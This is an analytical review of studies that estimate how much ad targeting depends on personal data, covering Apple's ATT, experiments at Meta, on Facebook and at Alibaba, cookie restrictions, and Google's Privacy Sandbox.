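The small share of revenue that Google Analytics credited to Meta makes the large estimates hard to explain. That share averaged 4% across all retailers, so it cannot have averaged more than 8% in the more dependent half. If those shops had lost all of these sales, their revenue would have fallen by no more than 8% on average. A fall of 37% requires Meta's ads to have caused several times as many sales as Google Analytics credited to them.

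That is possible. Google Analytics credits a sale to the last site the shopper came from, so someone who sees an ad on Instagram and types in the shop's address the next day isn't counted as a Meta customer. A shop that fails to win a customer this month also loses that customer's later orders. UCLA Anderson Review, summarising the published paper, gives much higher figures for Meta's share of traffic, about 60% at small firms and 30% at large ones. Those shares would make a large fall much easier to believe, but they measure visits, not revenue.

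Sales made on iPhones and iPads averaged 25% of the total, so even losing all of them could not cut revenue by 37%. Sales on other devices may also have fallen, because people often see an ad on a phone and buy on a laptop. More than half of the median retailer's revenue came from desktop computers. Worse training data could also have weakened the ads that Meta showed to Android users.

### Lost customers or the end of lockdown

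The pandemic pushed shoppers online in the year before ATT (April 2020 to April 2021), and shops then reopened. Growth in internet advertising revenue fell from 35% in 2021 to 10.8% in 2022, according to Digiday's *Two years into Apple's ATT, ad-tech still sees growth despite slowdowns* (2023). Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute much of that slowdown to Apple.

Comparing two groups of retailers avoids that error only if reopening affected both equally. Young fashion and beauty brands advertise heavily on Instagram, and they may have gained the most from lockdowns and had the most to lose afterwards.

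Several of the draft's results count against this explanation. Revenue in the two groups followed nearly identical trends in the year before ATT. When the researchers allowed each product category its own trend, the estimated fall shrank only from 37% to 33%. They also divided retailers by the share of revenue from iPhone and iPad users, and found a fall of about 41%. The two measures put 58% of retailers in the same group, only slightly more than the 50% expected if they were unrelated. Lockdown habits could explain both results only if they favoured both Instagram-reliant and iPhone-reliant shops. The timing is weaker evidence, because many shops were reopening while people were installing iOS 14.5.

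Customer records give the most direct evidence of a link to advertising. Aridor and colleagues had data on 222 advertisers from Shopify, which runs online shops and processes their payments. Shopify recognises returning customers by the email address or phone number they give at the checkout, which ATT does not affect. Shops count as "more dependent" on Meta if they spent an above-average share of their online advertising budget there (the average was 64%).

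At these shops, orders from new customers fell by 28.5% relative to the others. Orders from returning customers fell too, but not significantly. Worse targeting would produce this pattern, because a shop can email its old customers but has to find new ones through ads. The end of the lockdown boom could also have reduced the number of new customers, so the pattern supports the advertising explanation but doesn't prove it.

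The French competition authority has used the study against Apple's argument that ATT did not harm advertisers, according to the University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025). Maximilian Kaiser, one of the study's five researchers, is director of data science at Grips, which supplied the revenue data.

### Why 39% is not the data's share of persuasion

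Even with a perfect estimate of the revenue loss, we could not work out how much of an ad's effect depends on data unless we also knew what share of sales came from ads. Suppose a shop's revenue falls by 37%. Its ads lost 37% of their effect if they had produced all its sales, but 74% if they had produced only half.

Shops also changed how much they advertised. When Aridor and colleagues held ad spending constant in the Shopify data, the estimated fall in revenue shrank from about 21% to 14% and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the loss therefore came from buying fewer ads or different ones. Rivals may also have picked up the customers that Meta-reliant shops missed, which would widen the revenue gap between the two groups without reducing total sales.

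Other features of the comparison push the estimate down. The less dependent shops probably lost something too, and Meta still had its first-party data and the offsite data of everyone who allowed tracking. The revenue loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the data contributes. Meta's randomised experiment with offsite data measures that contribution more directly.

### Forecasts for iPhone and Android users

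*Have I Seen you Before* (Cecere and Lemaire, 2024) compared Meta's advertising forecasts for iPhone and Android users. Meta gives advertisers a planning tool that forecasts, for a chosen audience and budget, how often Meta will show an ad and how many people will act on it. From March to July 2021, Cecere and Lemaire collected daily forecasts for 1,032 American audiences, such as men aged 18 to 34 who like games, with a budget of €100 each. They requested every forecast twice, once for each type of phone.

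Here, "conversion rate" means the number of link clicks or app installations per 100 showings. The table shows how forecasts for iPhone users changed relative to those for Android users.

| Goal of the ad | Actions per showing | Price per showing |
|---|---|---|
| All ads | −7.5% | −10% |
| App installations | −21% | −12% |
| Clicks on a link | +1% | −6% |

In their comparison, Aridor and colleagues assumed that ATT would do little harm to campaigns optimised for clicks. Meta's forecasts for such campaigns barely changed, which supports the comparison.

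The result for app installations is harder to interpret. Finding people who will install an app takes more data than finding people who will click, so losing data should hurt targeting most for installations. But installations happen outside Meta's apps, so Meta could no longer count them reliably. That loss of measurement alone could produce the same contrast.

Cecere and Lemaire compare audiences of different sizes to test whether the conversion rate fell only because Meta could count fewer actions. The rate fell more for the largest audiences than for the smallest, and they see no reason why Meta's ability to count actions should depend on audience size. They think offsite data matters more for broad audiences because the system has to pick out the few interested people from a large crowd. The test makes a pure counting problem less likely, but it is indirect because Meta may also be better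 at estimating missing installations for some audiences than for others.

The forecasts come from Meta, which does not disclose how it makes them. Cecere and Lemaire argue that advertisers would soon abandon a tool whose forecasts were consistently wrong, and that a company trying to hide the damage would not have let these forecasts fall. Neither argument rules out that the June forecasts still reflected results from before ATT, as they might if the tool learns from past campaigns.

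The 7.5% also averages over many people whom ATT had not yet affected. Cecere and Lemaire start their "after" period on 12 May, when only about 13% of iPhone users had updated. When they start it on 26 June instead, when about 70% had updated, the fall is 10.5%. If 80% of those who had updated refused tracking, ATT had affected 56% of iPhone users by then. If the entire fall came from them, their conversion rate dropped by about 19% (10.5 ÷ 0.56). That is far below the 65% that Goldfarb and Tucker estimated for the European directive, but a click or an installation is easier to get than a change in what someone intends to buy.

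Prices are the weakest part of the evidence. Cecere and Lemaire do not claim that ATT caused the fall in iPhone ad prices relative to Android, because the two had begun to diverge before ATT took effect. Some advertisers moved their budgets from iPhone users to Android users, which would raise Android prices and make iPhone ads look cheaper by comparison. Prices rose for both groups. *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (Kesler, 2022) cites the best-known estimate of the damage, the $10 billion in advertising revenue that Facebook reportedly lost in the year after ATT. But Facebook's advertising revenue also grew, by about 12% in the United States and Canada between the first and second quarters of 2021, so the $10 billion only makes sense as a shortfall against what the company would otherwise have earned.

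## What do experiments find when they take the data away?

Apple's rule took data away from Meta, but it also changed how Meta counted sales, what advertisers bid and where they spent their budgets. In an experiment, researchers can withhold data about a random part of the audience while the rest of the market stays the same.

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2025), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues tested the effect of removing offsite tracking data for more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They took live campaigns that Meta was optimising for purchases and optimised a small part of each for clicks instead.

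Optimising ads for purchases relies on offsite data. Without that data, the last step before a purchase that Meta can observe is a click on the ad, so the obvious fallback for advertisers is to optimise for clicks.

### Two versions of each campaign

The experiment ran for one week in the autumn of 2021. The 2024 working paper, which has the same headline figures as the published version, describes what happened to each campaign:

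1. Meta set aside 5% of the campaign's target audience and 5% of its budget, and went on optimising for purchases.
2. It set aside another 5% of the audience and budget, and optimised for clicks.
3. In each slice, a random tenth of the people formed a holdout. When the campaign's ad won the auction for one of them, Meta showed the runner-up ad instead.
4. The researchers compared purchases by the other 90% with purchases by the holdout, which gave the incremental effect of the ads in each slice.

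The shop's code reported purchases from both slices, so the researchers could count buyers equally well with and without purchase optimisation. The studies of the GDPR and ATT lacked this advantage. The count still missed purchases made in physical shops or by people who had refused tracking.

For each slice, let $B_E$ be the number of buyers among the $N_E$ people eligible to see the ad, $B_H$ the number among the $N_H$ people in the holdout, and $d$ the advertising spend in dollars. Then

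$$\text{incremental customers per dollar} = \frac{1}{d}\left(B_E - B_H\,\frac{N_E}{N_H}\right)$$

A typical purchase-optimised slice had 6,911 eligible people, of whom seven bought, and a holdout of 767, of whom none did. Because the holdout was about a ninth the size, each purchase in it counts about nine times, so a single one would have changed the estimate from seven customers gained to two lost. One campaign's result is therefore very weak evidence of its true effect. The researchers treated each result as a true effect plus random noise of a known size, and estimated the spread of true effects that best explained all 70,909 results.

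### A 31% rise in cost is a 24% loss of effect

With purchase optimisation, the median campaign gained 26.2 incremental customers per $1,000 spent, or one for every $38.16. Switching to click optimisation reduced this by a median of 6.2 customers per $1,000. Subtracting that loss leaves 20.0 customers per $1,000, at $49.93 each.

The cost rose by 31%, but the ads lost 24% of their effect (6.2 ÷ 26.2). If $L$ is the share of the effect that an advertiser loses, the cost per customer rises by a factor of

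$$\frac{1}{1-L}$$

With $L$ at 0.24, the cost is multiplied by about 1.31. The cost rises faster as losses grow, and it doubles when half the effect is lost. An advertiser with the median weekly budget of $1,259 gets 25 new customers a week instead of 33 after switching to clicks.

The loss varied between types of advertiser, as the medians show:

| Campaigns | Customers per $1,000, optimising for purchases | Fewer when optimising for clicks | Share lost |
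|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 26.2 | 6.2 | 24% |
| Including campaigns with few purchases | 13.5 | 2.6 | 19% |
| Small advertisers | 80.9 | 17.6 | 22% |
| Large advertisers | 13.5 | 3.8 | 28% |
| Online shops | 21.5 | 6.4 | 30% |
| Retail | 33.4 | 5.4 | 16% |
| Main sample, six months later | 8.9 | 2.4 | 27% |

The main sample contains only campaigns on course for at least 50 purchases a week, the minimum that Meta recommends for purchase optimisation. Most campaigns fell short of that. Adding those with at least one recorded purchase reduces the rise in cost from 31% to 24%. Adding the campaigns with no recorded purchases as well reduces it to 18%, assuming that they gained nothing from advertising with or without the data.

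The 24% also divides the median loss by the median effect, which may come from different campaigns. Averages give a much smaller figure, a loss of 7.5 customers out of 105.9, or 7%. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer medians because a few extreme results, probably caused by faulty tracking code, dominate the averages. The averages are also inconsistent. Small and large advertisers each make up half the sample, and their average losses were 30.5 and 5.0, so the overall average should be close to 18 rather than 7.5. The medians are steadier, but they have changed too. In slides from 2023, the same team put the rise in cost at 35%.

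### Who lost most

Campaigns varied widely in effectiveness even with the data available. An incremental customer cost $241.95 at the 10th percentile of effectiveness and $5.86 at the 90th. Most campaigns did worse when they relied on clicks, with losses ranging from 0.4 to 20.5 customers per $1,000.

About one in ten campaigns would have gained customers by targeting people likely to click instead, perhaps because this would have reached fewer people who would have bought anyway.

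Without offsite data, small advertisers, those who had spent less than the median on Meta in the previous eight weeks, lost 17.6 customers per $1,000, against 3.8 for large ones. Wernerfelt and colleagues conclude that losing the data hurts small advertisers more. In percentage terms, large advertisers lost more, because small advertisers' ads worked so much better to begin with. Small advertisers' cost per customer rose by 28%, from $12.37 to $15.82, while large advertisers' rose by about 39%, from $74.06 to $103.03. Customers lost per dollar seems the better measure of harm to a small business with a fixed budget, but the result doesn't show that small advertisers depend on the data for a larger share of their ads' effect.

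The researchers also measured purchases in one week six months later. A customer gained through the experiment who bought in that week had cost $112.69 with purchase optimisation and would have cost $154.77 with click optimisation, 37% more. So the extra customers gained by using offsite data were not all one-time buyers. This evidence is weaker than the first week's, because nobody recorded purchases in the months between, and an advertiser may have kept showing ads to people who responded the first time. In the 2023 slides, the increase was only 16%.

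Wernerfelt and Moakler worked at Meta when they did the research, and Moakler owned Meta stock. Meta has an interest in showing that offsite data helps small businesses. It could review the paper for confidential information but could not block publication because of the findings, and the other two researchers had no financial relationship with the company. The random holdouts and the low opt-out rate (only 6% of the accounts that saw the notice opted out) leave little room to bias the result, though the choice of what to compare leaves more.

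### What a real restriction would change

The 31% may overstate the effect of a real restriction, because nearly all of the competing ads in the experiment still used purchase data. Wernerfelt and colleagues say they measured the effect on one advertiser who switches alone. The click-optimised ads had to bid against rivals who could recognise likely buyers. If a law took the data from everyone, those rivals would lose that advantage too, ad prices might fall, and platforms would have a strong reason to develop other ways of finding buyers.

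The experiment used a simpler click-optimisation model because Meta's own was too hard to build in, and this pushes the result in the same direction. A separate test found that the simpler model's cost per purchase was 10% higher. The researchers report that allowing for this changed their main result little, but applying a 10% improvement directly to the medians would raise the click slice from 20.0 customers to 22.0 and cut the loss from 24% to 16%.

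Other features of the experiment make it understate the loss. The researchers changed only what Meta's model predicted. The model still used the same information to make its predictions, including some from offsite data. For example, it might predict that Ana will click on a shoe ad partly because other companies have reported her purchases. Removing every trace of offsite data was impractical, and Wernerfelt and colleagues argue that their estimate is a lower bound on what an advertiser acting alone would lose without it. The experiment also took place after ATT, so Meta had already lost the purchase records of everyone who had refused tracking.

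These errors may not cancel out. The 24% is best read as the value of one use of offsite data to one advertiser whose competitors change nothing. It doesn't measure the value of other uses, such as retargeting, the effect on people's privacy, or whether people were better off with the products they bought.

### Ads meant for somebody else

Meta kept all of its first-party data in that experiment. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) went further and broke the link between the person and the ad, without Facebook's help. In 2024 they recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who each installed a Chrome extension. For six weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did, and then it began to change the ads for some of them.

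In one group of 538 people, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had recently chosen for another participant. In a control group of 445 people, it replaced each ad with itself, so that side effects of the software, such as slower loading and disabled comments, would not be mistaken for an effect of targeting.

Clicks on ads fell by 0.25 standard deviations over the next six weeks, where a standard deviation measures how much clicks vary from one person and day to another. That is a fall of 0.093 clicks a day, which is more than the control group's average of 0.067 clicks a day (one a fortnight). The fall can exceed that average because the people whose ads were replaced had clicked more than the control group before the change, at about 0.2 clicks a day against 0.1, perhaps because of a few very heavy clickers. When the researchers transformed the data to give such people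 less weight, clicks fell by roughly 70%, which is a better but still rough guide to the size of the effect.

Replacing people's ads hardly changed how long they spent on Facebook at first. Over 19 weeks, however, they spent 1.7 fewer minutes a day on the site and saw fewer posts and comments, a fall of 13% in both cases. Apparently they took a while to notice that the ads had become less interesting. A persuasion system that loses data may therefore also lose some of its audience, and a one-week experiment like Meta's is too short to detect this.

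The 13% fall in time is less certain than the fall in clicks. It was no longer significant in the untransformed data under a stricter statistical method that allows for each person's behaviour being similar from day to day, though it was significant in the transformed data. Nearly half of the participants had dropped out by the nineteenth week, at similar rates in every group. The extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas much Facebook use happens on phones. People with replaced ads asked for about as much money to give up Facebook for four weeks as the control group did.

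In a third group, the extension hid most ads. That cut the share of ads in what people saw by 82% but raised their time on Facebook by only about 6%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to have minded irrelevant ads more than ads in general.

Replacing ads left much of the targeting intact. The extension could not replace video ads or ads with several images, and it did not replace ads already on the screen when the page loaded. The substitutes came from other people who had answered the same recruitment ads, so they probably suited the participants better than ads picked at random from all of Facebook would have. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured how far each person's age, sex, race, education and income were from those of an advertiser's usual audience, and replacement increased this distance by only 11%. The extension did not record purchases, so the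 experiment does not show whether the missing clicks would have led to sales.

### Alibaba's home page without personal data

The most drastic experiment ran for one ordinary day in the summer of 2019 at Alibaba, China's largest online marketplace. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied 555,800 customers who opened the app's home page, an endless feed of recommended products. For a random half, the recommendation algorithm could not use demographics or past browsing, clicks and purchases. It still had data on products and sellers, so it recommended whatever was popular.

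According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, the number of different products on the home page dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90% of the places. Page views fell by 33.6%, the click-through rate by 75.3% and the value of sales by 81.1%. Sales by small and medium-sized sellers fell by 90%, compared with 79% for leading ones. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a university summary of the study, reports that purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns.

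Without personalised recommendations, sales that began on Alibaba's home page fell by 81%, but many customers searched for what the home page no longer offered. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tracked the same customers' spending through the search bar, which the experiment left unchanged. For every 100 yuan that the control group spent through recommendations, customers without personalised recommendations spent 19, but they spent 43 more than the control group through search. Search therefore recovered about 53% of the lost sales, reducing the net loss from 81 yuan to 38.

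The loss looks even smaller as a share of everything these customers bought. Yuan and colleagues report that purchases through search rose by 6.4%. If that figure refers to the value of sales, customers were already spending almost seven times as much through search as through recommendations. The 38 yuan would then be about 5% of their combined spending through both channels.

A recommendation system without personal data can still create demand, but for the same products in everyone. Without personal data, the home page showed customers about four times as many groceries and furniture items as before, because these sell to almost everyone, and customers then searched for 20% more products in those categories. In categories the home page showed far less, such as clothing, searches rose by 9% as people looked for what they already had in mind.

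Three of the five researchers on the main study worked at Alibaba, whose business depends on personalised recommendations. The experiment lasted one day, and Alibaba took the data out of an algorithm designed around it without giving its engineers time to build a good alternative. A company facing a permanent ban would do better. On the other hand, customers who kept finding a dull home page might have stopped opening the app, as the Facebook users with irrelevant ads spent less time on the site after some weeks.

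### Location and past behaviour

A law may restrict one kind of personal data but not another. *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) compares the value of a phone's exact location with the value of a person's record of seeing and clicking ads. It uses October 2015 data from a company that placed banner ads in mobile apps in a large Asian country. The sample covers 10.3 million showings of ten ads to 439,157 new users.

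The company's auction chose ads partly at random, with known probabilities, so Mosaffa and Rafieian could estimate, without withholding any data, what would have happened under other rules. To evaluate a rule based on location, for example, they look at the occasions when the auction happened to show the ad that the rule would have chosen. If the auction had a one-in-four chance of showing that ad, they count the occasion four times, so that it also stands in for the three in which the auction showed something else.

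They estimated the click-through rate under four sets of data:

| Data used to choose the ad | Gain in clicks over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Context only, such as the app and type of phone | 20.4% |
| Context and location | 28.7% |
| Context and past behaviour | 30.3% |
| Context, location and past behaviour | 41.5% |

Removing location from the full set of data reduces clicks by 8% (from 141.5 to 130.3, where the baseline is 100). Removing past behaviour reduces them by 9%, and removing both reduces them by 15%.

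The value of location data depended on how many ads the user had already seen. After only one or two ads, the company had almost no behaviour to learn from, and location alone did about as well as all the data combined. Between roughly five and 25 ads, location and behavioural data worked best together, and adding location improved results by almost 20%. After 25 ads, location added little, because the user's clicks already revealed most of what location could show about their tastes.

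So a ban on location tracking would hurt this advertising company little among its established users, and it would do little to protect those users from being targeted. The estimates probably understate what data is worth to a larger system, because a rule that picks from ten ads has few chances to find a good match and the researchers followed nobody for more than ten days. The estimates also cover only clicks.

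### Comparing the losses

| Experiment | What the researchers took away | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wernerfelt and colleagues | Offsite purchases as the goal of ad delivery | Incremental customers per dollar | 24% |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | The match between person and ad, for most ads | Clicks on ads | roughly 70% |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | The same | Time on Facebook over 19 weeks | 13% |
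| Sun and colleagues | All personal data behind home-page recommendations | Click-through rate | 75% |
| Sun and colleagues | The same | Sales through the home page | 81% |
| Yuan and colleagues | The same | Sales through the home page and search | about 5%, a rough calculation |
| Mosaffa and Rafieian | Location | Clicks on ads | 8% |
| Mosaffa and Rafieian | Location and past behaviour | Clicks on ads | 15% |

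Much of the variation comes from what data the system still had. Alibaba's home page could use only popularity, and the substitute Facebook ads had been chosen for someone else. Clicks fell by similar amounts in both cases, although the products, countries and years were different. In the Meta experiment, the company still had data on what people followed, watched and tapped in its own apps, and the ads kept three quarters of their effect. This suggests that first-party data contributes more to targeting than offsite data. The comparison is loose, because no experiment removed each kind of data in turn from the same system and measured the same outcome.

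The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Clicks and sales credited to one channel fall sharply because the data helps the system find them. Some of those buyers find the product anyway, as Alibaba's customers did through search. That may also be why Aridor and colleagues measured a larger fall in click-through rates after ATT (37%) than Meta's loss of incremental customers (24%), although the data removed also differed between the two studies.

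## Do advertisers and platforms make up the loss?

Most experiments that take data away last between a day and a few months, which gives advertisers little time to adapt. With more time they can collect other data, build new models or move their budgets. If they recover most of what they lost, a short experiment overstates how much a permanent limit on data would reduce persuasion.

### What an untracked person is worth

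The simplest measure of the short-run loss is how much less advertisers pay to show an ad to someone they can't track. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, measured this price gap with records from an ad exchange, where advertisers bid for each showing of an ad. Since 2010, an American industry scheme called AdChoices has let people opt out of ads based on their browsing. Ads shown to people who had opted out brought in 52% less than comparable ads shown to everyone else, a loss of about $8.58 in ad spending per person who opted out. But few people used the scheme, and those who had opted out accounted for only 0.23% of American ad impressions.

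In *The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers*, Laub, Miller and Skiera (2024) review estimates of publishers' losses without tracking, from 5.7% at one large American publisher to 70% from the UK competition authority, and add two of their own. Ad prices without tracking were 18% lower on 111 websites in 2016 and 23% lower in 10,526 apps in 2023. General news sites lost more than niche ones, as Goldfarb and Tucker's results suggest they would. When Google disabled third-party cookies in a randomised test in 2019, news publishers lost 62% of their revenue on average.

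Laub and colleagues also found that most of the tracking data's value to publishers came from the user ID, the code that lets an advertiser recognise the same person again. The record of sites the person had visited, which most users find intrusive, added little for most publishers. An ID alone lets advertisers cap how often someone sees an ad or match the ad to a later purchase, so much of the price gap may reflect the value of recognising people rather than knowing their tastes.

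Old data seems to matter less than new data. Miller and Skiera (2023), in *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions*, followed the cookies of 54,127 users for about two and a half years. The average cookie lasted 279 days and was worth €2.52 in ad revenue. They estimate that deleting every cookie after one year would reduce the total value of cookies by about 9%, and deleting them after two years would reduce it by about 5%. The loss would fall mainly on a minority of cookies, since only 13% became more valuable per day as they aged, and those were worth about four times the average.

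Ads for untrackable users can sell for much less than ads for trackable users even when publishers as a whole lose nothing. Suppose advertisers spend $100 on 100 ads, at $1 each. Half of the users then become untrackable, and advertisers move $20 of their spending to the other half. Ads for untrackable users now cost $0.60 and the others cost $1.40, a difference of 57% of the higher price, but publishers still earn $100. To find out whether publishers lose money, researchers have to study both groups long enough to see whether the gap lasts.

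### Apple's block on cookies in iPhone browsers

In *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*, Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier change. In September 2020, seven months before ATT, Apple's iOS 14 blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser, including Chrome. Their data came from a company that manages advertising for thousands of American websites, mostly blogs on topics such as food and parenting. For one Monday in each month from January 2020 to September 2021, the company supplied the prices of 100,000 randomly chosen ads.

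The researchers compared ads on iPhones with ads on Android phones, which the block did not affect. Before the block, iPhone ads mostly earned publishers more than Android ads. Afterwards, iPhone ads earned less until June 2021, and from then on both earned about the same. Over the whole period after the block, revenue per impression fell by an average of 1.2%.

Advertisers could still track many iPhone owners on their computers. Because advertisers now had fewer chances to show these people targeted ads, the remaining chances became more valuable. Kircher and colleagues compared prices for ads in Safari on Macs, where earlier restrictions had already left fewer than a fifth of users with a usable cookie, with prices for other desktop ads. The other desktop prices rose by 3.7% relative to Safari prices. This increase also faded, by about May 2021 on Windows and July in Chrome on Macs.

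The researchers weight the two effects by the share of ads on iPhones (55%) and desktops (13%):

$$0.55 \times (-1.2\%) + 0.13 \times 3.7\% \approx -0.2\%$$

This estimate is probably too low because it applies an average across websites to a share of ads. The 1.2% average gives every website equal weight, but large sites lost considerably more than small ones. The graphs, which give every ad equal weight, show a much steeper fall on iPhones.

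iPhone ads used to earn more than Android ads, so if that premium would have lasted, publishers had not fully recovered by the end of the study, even though iPhone prices had caught up with Android prices. Prices caught up just as ATT took effect, between April and June 2021. ATT made people harder to track in iPhone apps, which may have made iPhone websites relatively more attractive to some advertisers.

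The largest gap in the evidence is the number of ads sold. A publisher that sells 90 ads instead of 100 at the same price loses 10% of its revenue, but its revenue per impression doesn't change. Kircher and colleagues had a sample of sold ads, so they could not count unsold spaces. They did find that cheap ad networks, which fill spaces nobody else wants, bought a larger share of iPhone ads after the block, and the difference lasted until the end of the study.

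### Replacing the identifier

Kircher and colleagues think the recovery came from new ways to recognise people. One is Google's Publisher Provided ID, a code that a website assigns to its own visitor and passes to Google when it sells an ad. Google extended it to automated ad sales in March 2021. By May, Google's system marked almost all iPhone ads in the sample as eligible for personalisation again, up from almost none in the months after the block. The label means advertisers were allowed to personalise these ads, though they may have had less data for doing so.

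Other replacements start from an email address. A company turns the address into a code that is the same on every participating site. The code does much of what a third-party cookie did, and deleting cookies doesn't remove it. By October 2020, 25 ad-selling platforms had adopted one such code, LiveRamp's RampID.

Advertisers can also track people from the shop's own server, which the browser doesn't control. *Client-side and Server-side Tracking on Meta* (El fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms such as Meta promote this as a way round browser restrictions. Some companies broke Apple's rules by replacing the forbidden identifier with one derived from fingerprinting, according to *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of iPhone apps cited by Miller and Skiera.

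### Predicting people from other people's data

A company can also fill the gap without identifying anyone who refused. Modelled conversions, which Meta adopted after ATT, are one example. Suppose 1,000 clicks on an ad come from people who allow tracking, and 30 of them buy. Another 4,000 clicks come from people who refused. The company estimates total purchases as

$$\hat C = C_{\text{seen}} + n_{\text{refused}} \times \hat p = 30 + 4{,}000 \times 0.03 = 150$$

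where $\hat p$ is the purchase rate predicted for people who refused, here simply the rate among those who allowed tracking. If people who refuse are less likely to buy, and their true rate is 2%, the real total is 110 and the estimate is 36% too high. The two groups do differ. Johnson, Shriver and Du found that people who opted out of AdChoices tended to be more technologically sophisticated.

The same method works for targeting. If Ana refuses tracking but reads a running blog, a model trained on the purchases of people who allowed tracking can still predict that she might want running shoes, because other readers of such blogs bought them. Her refusal keeps her own purchases out of the model, but it does little to stop the prediction as long as enough people like her agree to tracking.

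Whether enough people consent to tracking depends more on the number of purchases a company can still see than on the share. The relative error in a count of $n$ purchases is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose only 18% of purchases remain visible, the share of American Apple traffic that companies could track after ATT. A shop that used to see 50 purchases now sees nine, and its error rises from 14% to 33%. A platform that used to see five million now sees 900,000, and its error stays at about 0.1% or less. Refusals that leave a small shop with too little data for a reliable estimate therefore have little effect on a large platform's accuracy, provided that the people who consent resemble those who don't.

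Some targeting can work without individual records. *Blind targeting* (Shchetkina, 2025) considers an advertiser who wants to know which people an ad influences. The platform answers only a limited number of questions about group averages and adds random noise to each answer. The noise shrinks as the group grows, so an average over 100,000 people has a hundredth of the noise of an average over 1,000. The method starts with large groups, then uses the remaining questions on groups for which it is still unclear whether the ad is worth its cost.

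Shchetkina tested the method on data about 14 million people from the advertising company Criteo. With fewer than 50 noisy averages, it did 97–101% as well as a leading method that used 600,000 individual records. A simpler method that cut the data into equal slices fell to 33% in one setting. Shchetkina concludes that targeting needs little information when the groups are broad. In simulations, where she knew the best possible targeting, her method achieved 67% of the potential gain, and it did worst when similar people responded very differently to an ad. The method protects people only while the advertiser is learning, because somebody using the result still has to know which group a person belongs to when they open the page.

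### Keeping the data in the browser

Google tried to replace third-party cookies with a set of tools called Privacy Sandbox, which kept much of the data on the user's device. With its retargeting tool, a shop could ask Ana's browser to add her to a group such as "looked at running shoes". The browser kept her groups private and ran the ad auction on her device, so the shop's ad could appear on a news site she visited later without anyone recording that she had been to both sites.

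In early 2024 Google ran a test that outside companies and researchers could use. Chrome randomly chose 1% of its users as a comparison group that kept cookies. It removed cookies for another 1%, of whom three quarters had Privacy Sandbox instead and one quarter had no replacement. Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu (2024) analysed the results for more than 2,000 advertisers in *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting*. The table uses figures from Johnson's slides on the same test, *The Economics of PEAT*.

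| Outcome, relative to users with cookies | No cookies | Privacy Sandbox | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ads | −88.3% | −47.4% | 46.3% |
| Conversions after a click | −89.0% | −50.2% | 43.5% |
| All conversions | −4.4% | −3.6% | 18.7%, very imprecise |

Privacy Sandbox recovered nearly half of the lost clicks. Advertisers also spent less on these users, mainly because few publishers offered ad space through the new system. For each dollar spent, Privacy Sandbox produced 86.4% as many clicks and 81.8% as many conversions after a click as ordinary retargeting. So the tool worked fairly well, and the totals might have been higher if more publishers had taken part.

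The last row is the best guide to persuasion because it includes people who bought without clicking. Because assignment was random, the 4.4% fall is an estimate of the sales retargeting caused. If conversions after a click had made up 10% of all conversions, losing 89% of them would have cut the total by 8.9%. That is twice the measured fall, so about half of those buyers would have bought anyway. Johnson doesn't give the actual share. The test may understate what cookies were worth, because some ad sellers used "ID bridging", which attaches an identifier from another source to a user whose browser had no cookie.

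Privacy Sandbox helped publishers much less. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) used the same test to study more than 200 million impressions at over 5,000 publishers. Removing cookies cut publishers' revenue by 29.1%, and Privacy Sandbox restored 4.2% of that loss. *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, Boston University's summary of the published version, puts the fall at about 35% overall and 66% in the EU. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation, an industry body, helped pay for the research.

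Revenue per impression can overstate how much revenue the tools recover, because it leaves out ads that never load. In an early version of this result, from Johnson's slides, ad prices were 28% lower without cookies and 25% lower with Privacy Sandbox, which suggests that the tools recovered 11% of the loss. But the auction on the user's device was slow, and 3.1% of ads never loaded. Counting those as zero revenue reduces the recovery to 2.8%.

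The UK competition authority's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), which drew on results from Google and 24 other companies, found that publishers' revenue per impression fell by around 30% even with the new tools. Google's own services could use other data. When Google replaced cookies with Privacy Sandbox for measuring conversions, it lost up to 10% of ad revenue on its search engine and 10–20% on YouTube. The authority thought results might have improved as more companies adopted the tools and invested in other identifiers. That can no longer be tested, because Google decided in April 2025 to keep third-party cookies and retired most of the tools that October.

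### What happened to apps after ATT

If ATT had permanently destroyed much of the value of advertising, developers who depend on ad revenue should have left the App Store or started charging. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, tested this with data on every app available in both Apple's and Google's stores in the 18 months around ATT. In their June 2026 revision, they report that the number of apps on the App Store fell at first, because fewer new apps arrived and not because existing apps left, and then quickly rebounded.

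Developers slightly changed the ready-made code in their apps, using fewer components for selling ads and more for payments and logins. A login gives the developer its own way to recognise a user, so some of this change may be a move towards first-party data. Cheyre and colleagues found no meaningful change in how many reviews apps received or how highly users rated them.

Prices barely changed either. Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* compared more than 580,000 Apple apps with apps on Google's store and found a small short-run shift towards paid apps and in-app payments. The trade publication PPC Land reports later figures from a four-year study, in which the paid share of surviving apps rose from 10.92% to 11.67% in the two years after ATT but fell to 10.38% by 2025. The share with in-app payments kept rising, from 21.81% to 27.06%, which may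 also reflect the wider move towards subscriptions.

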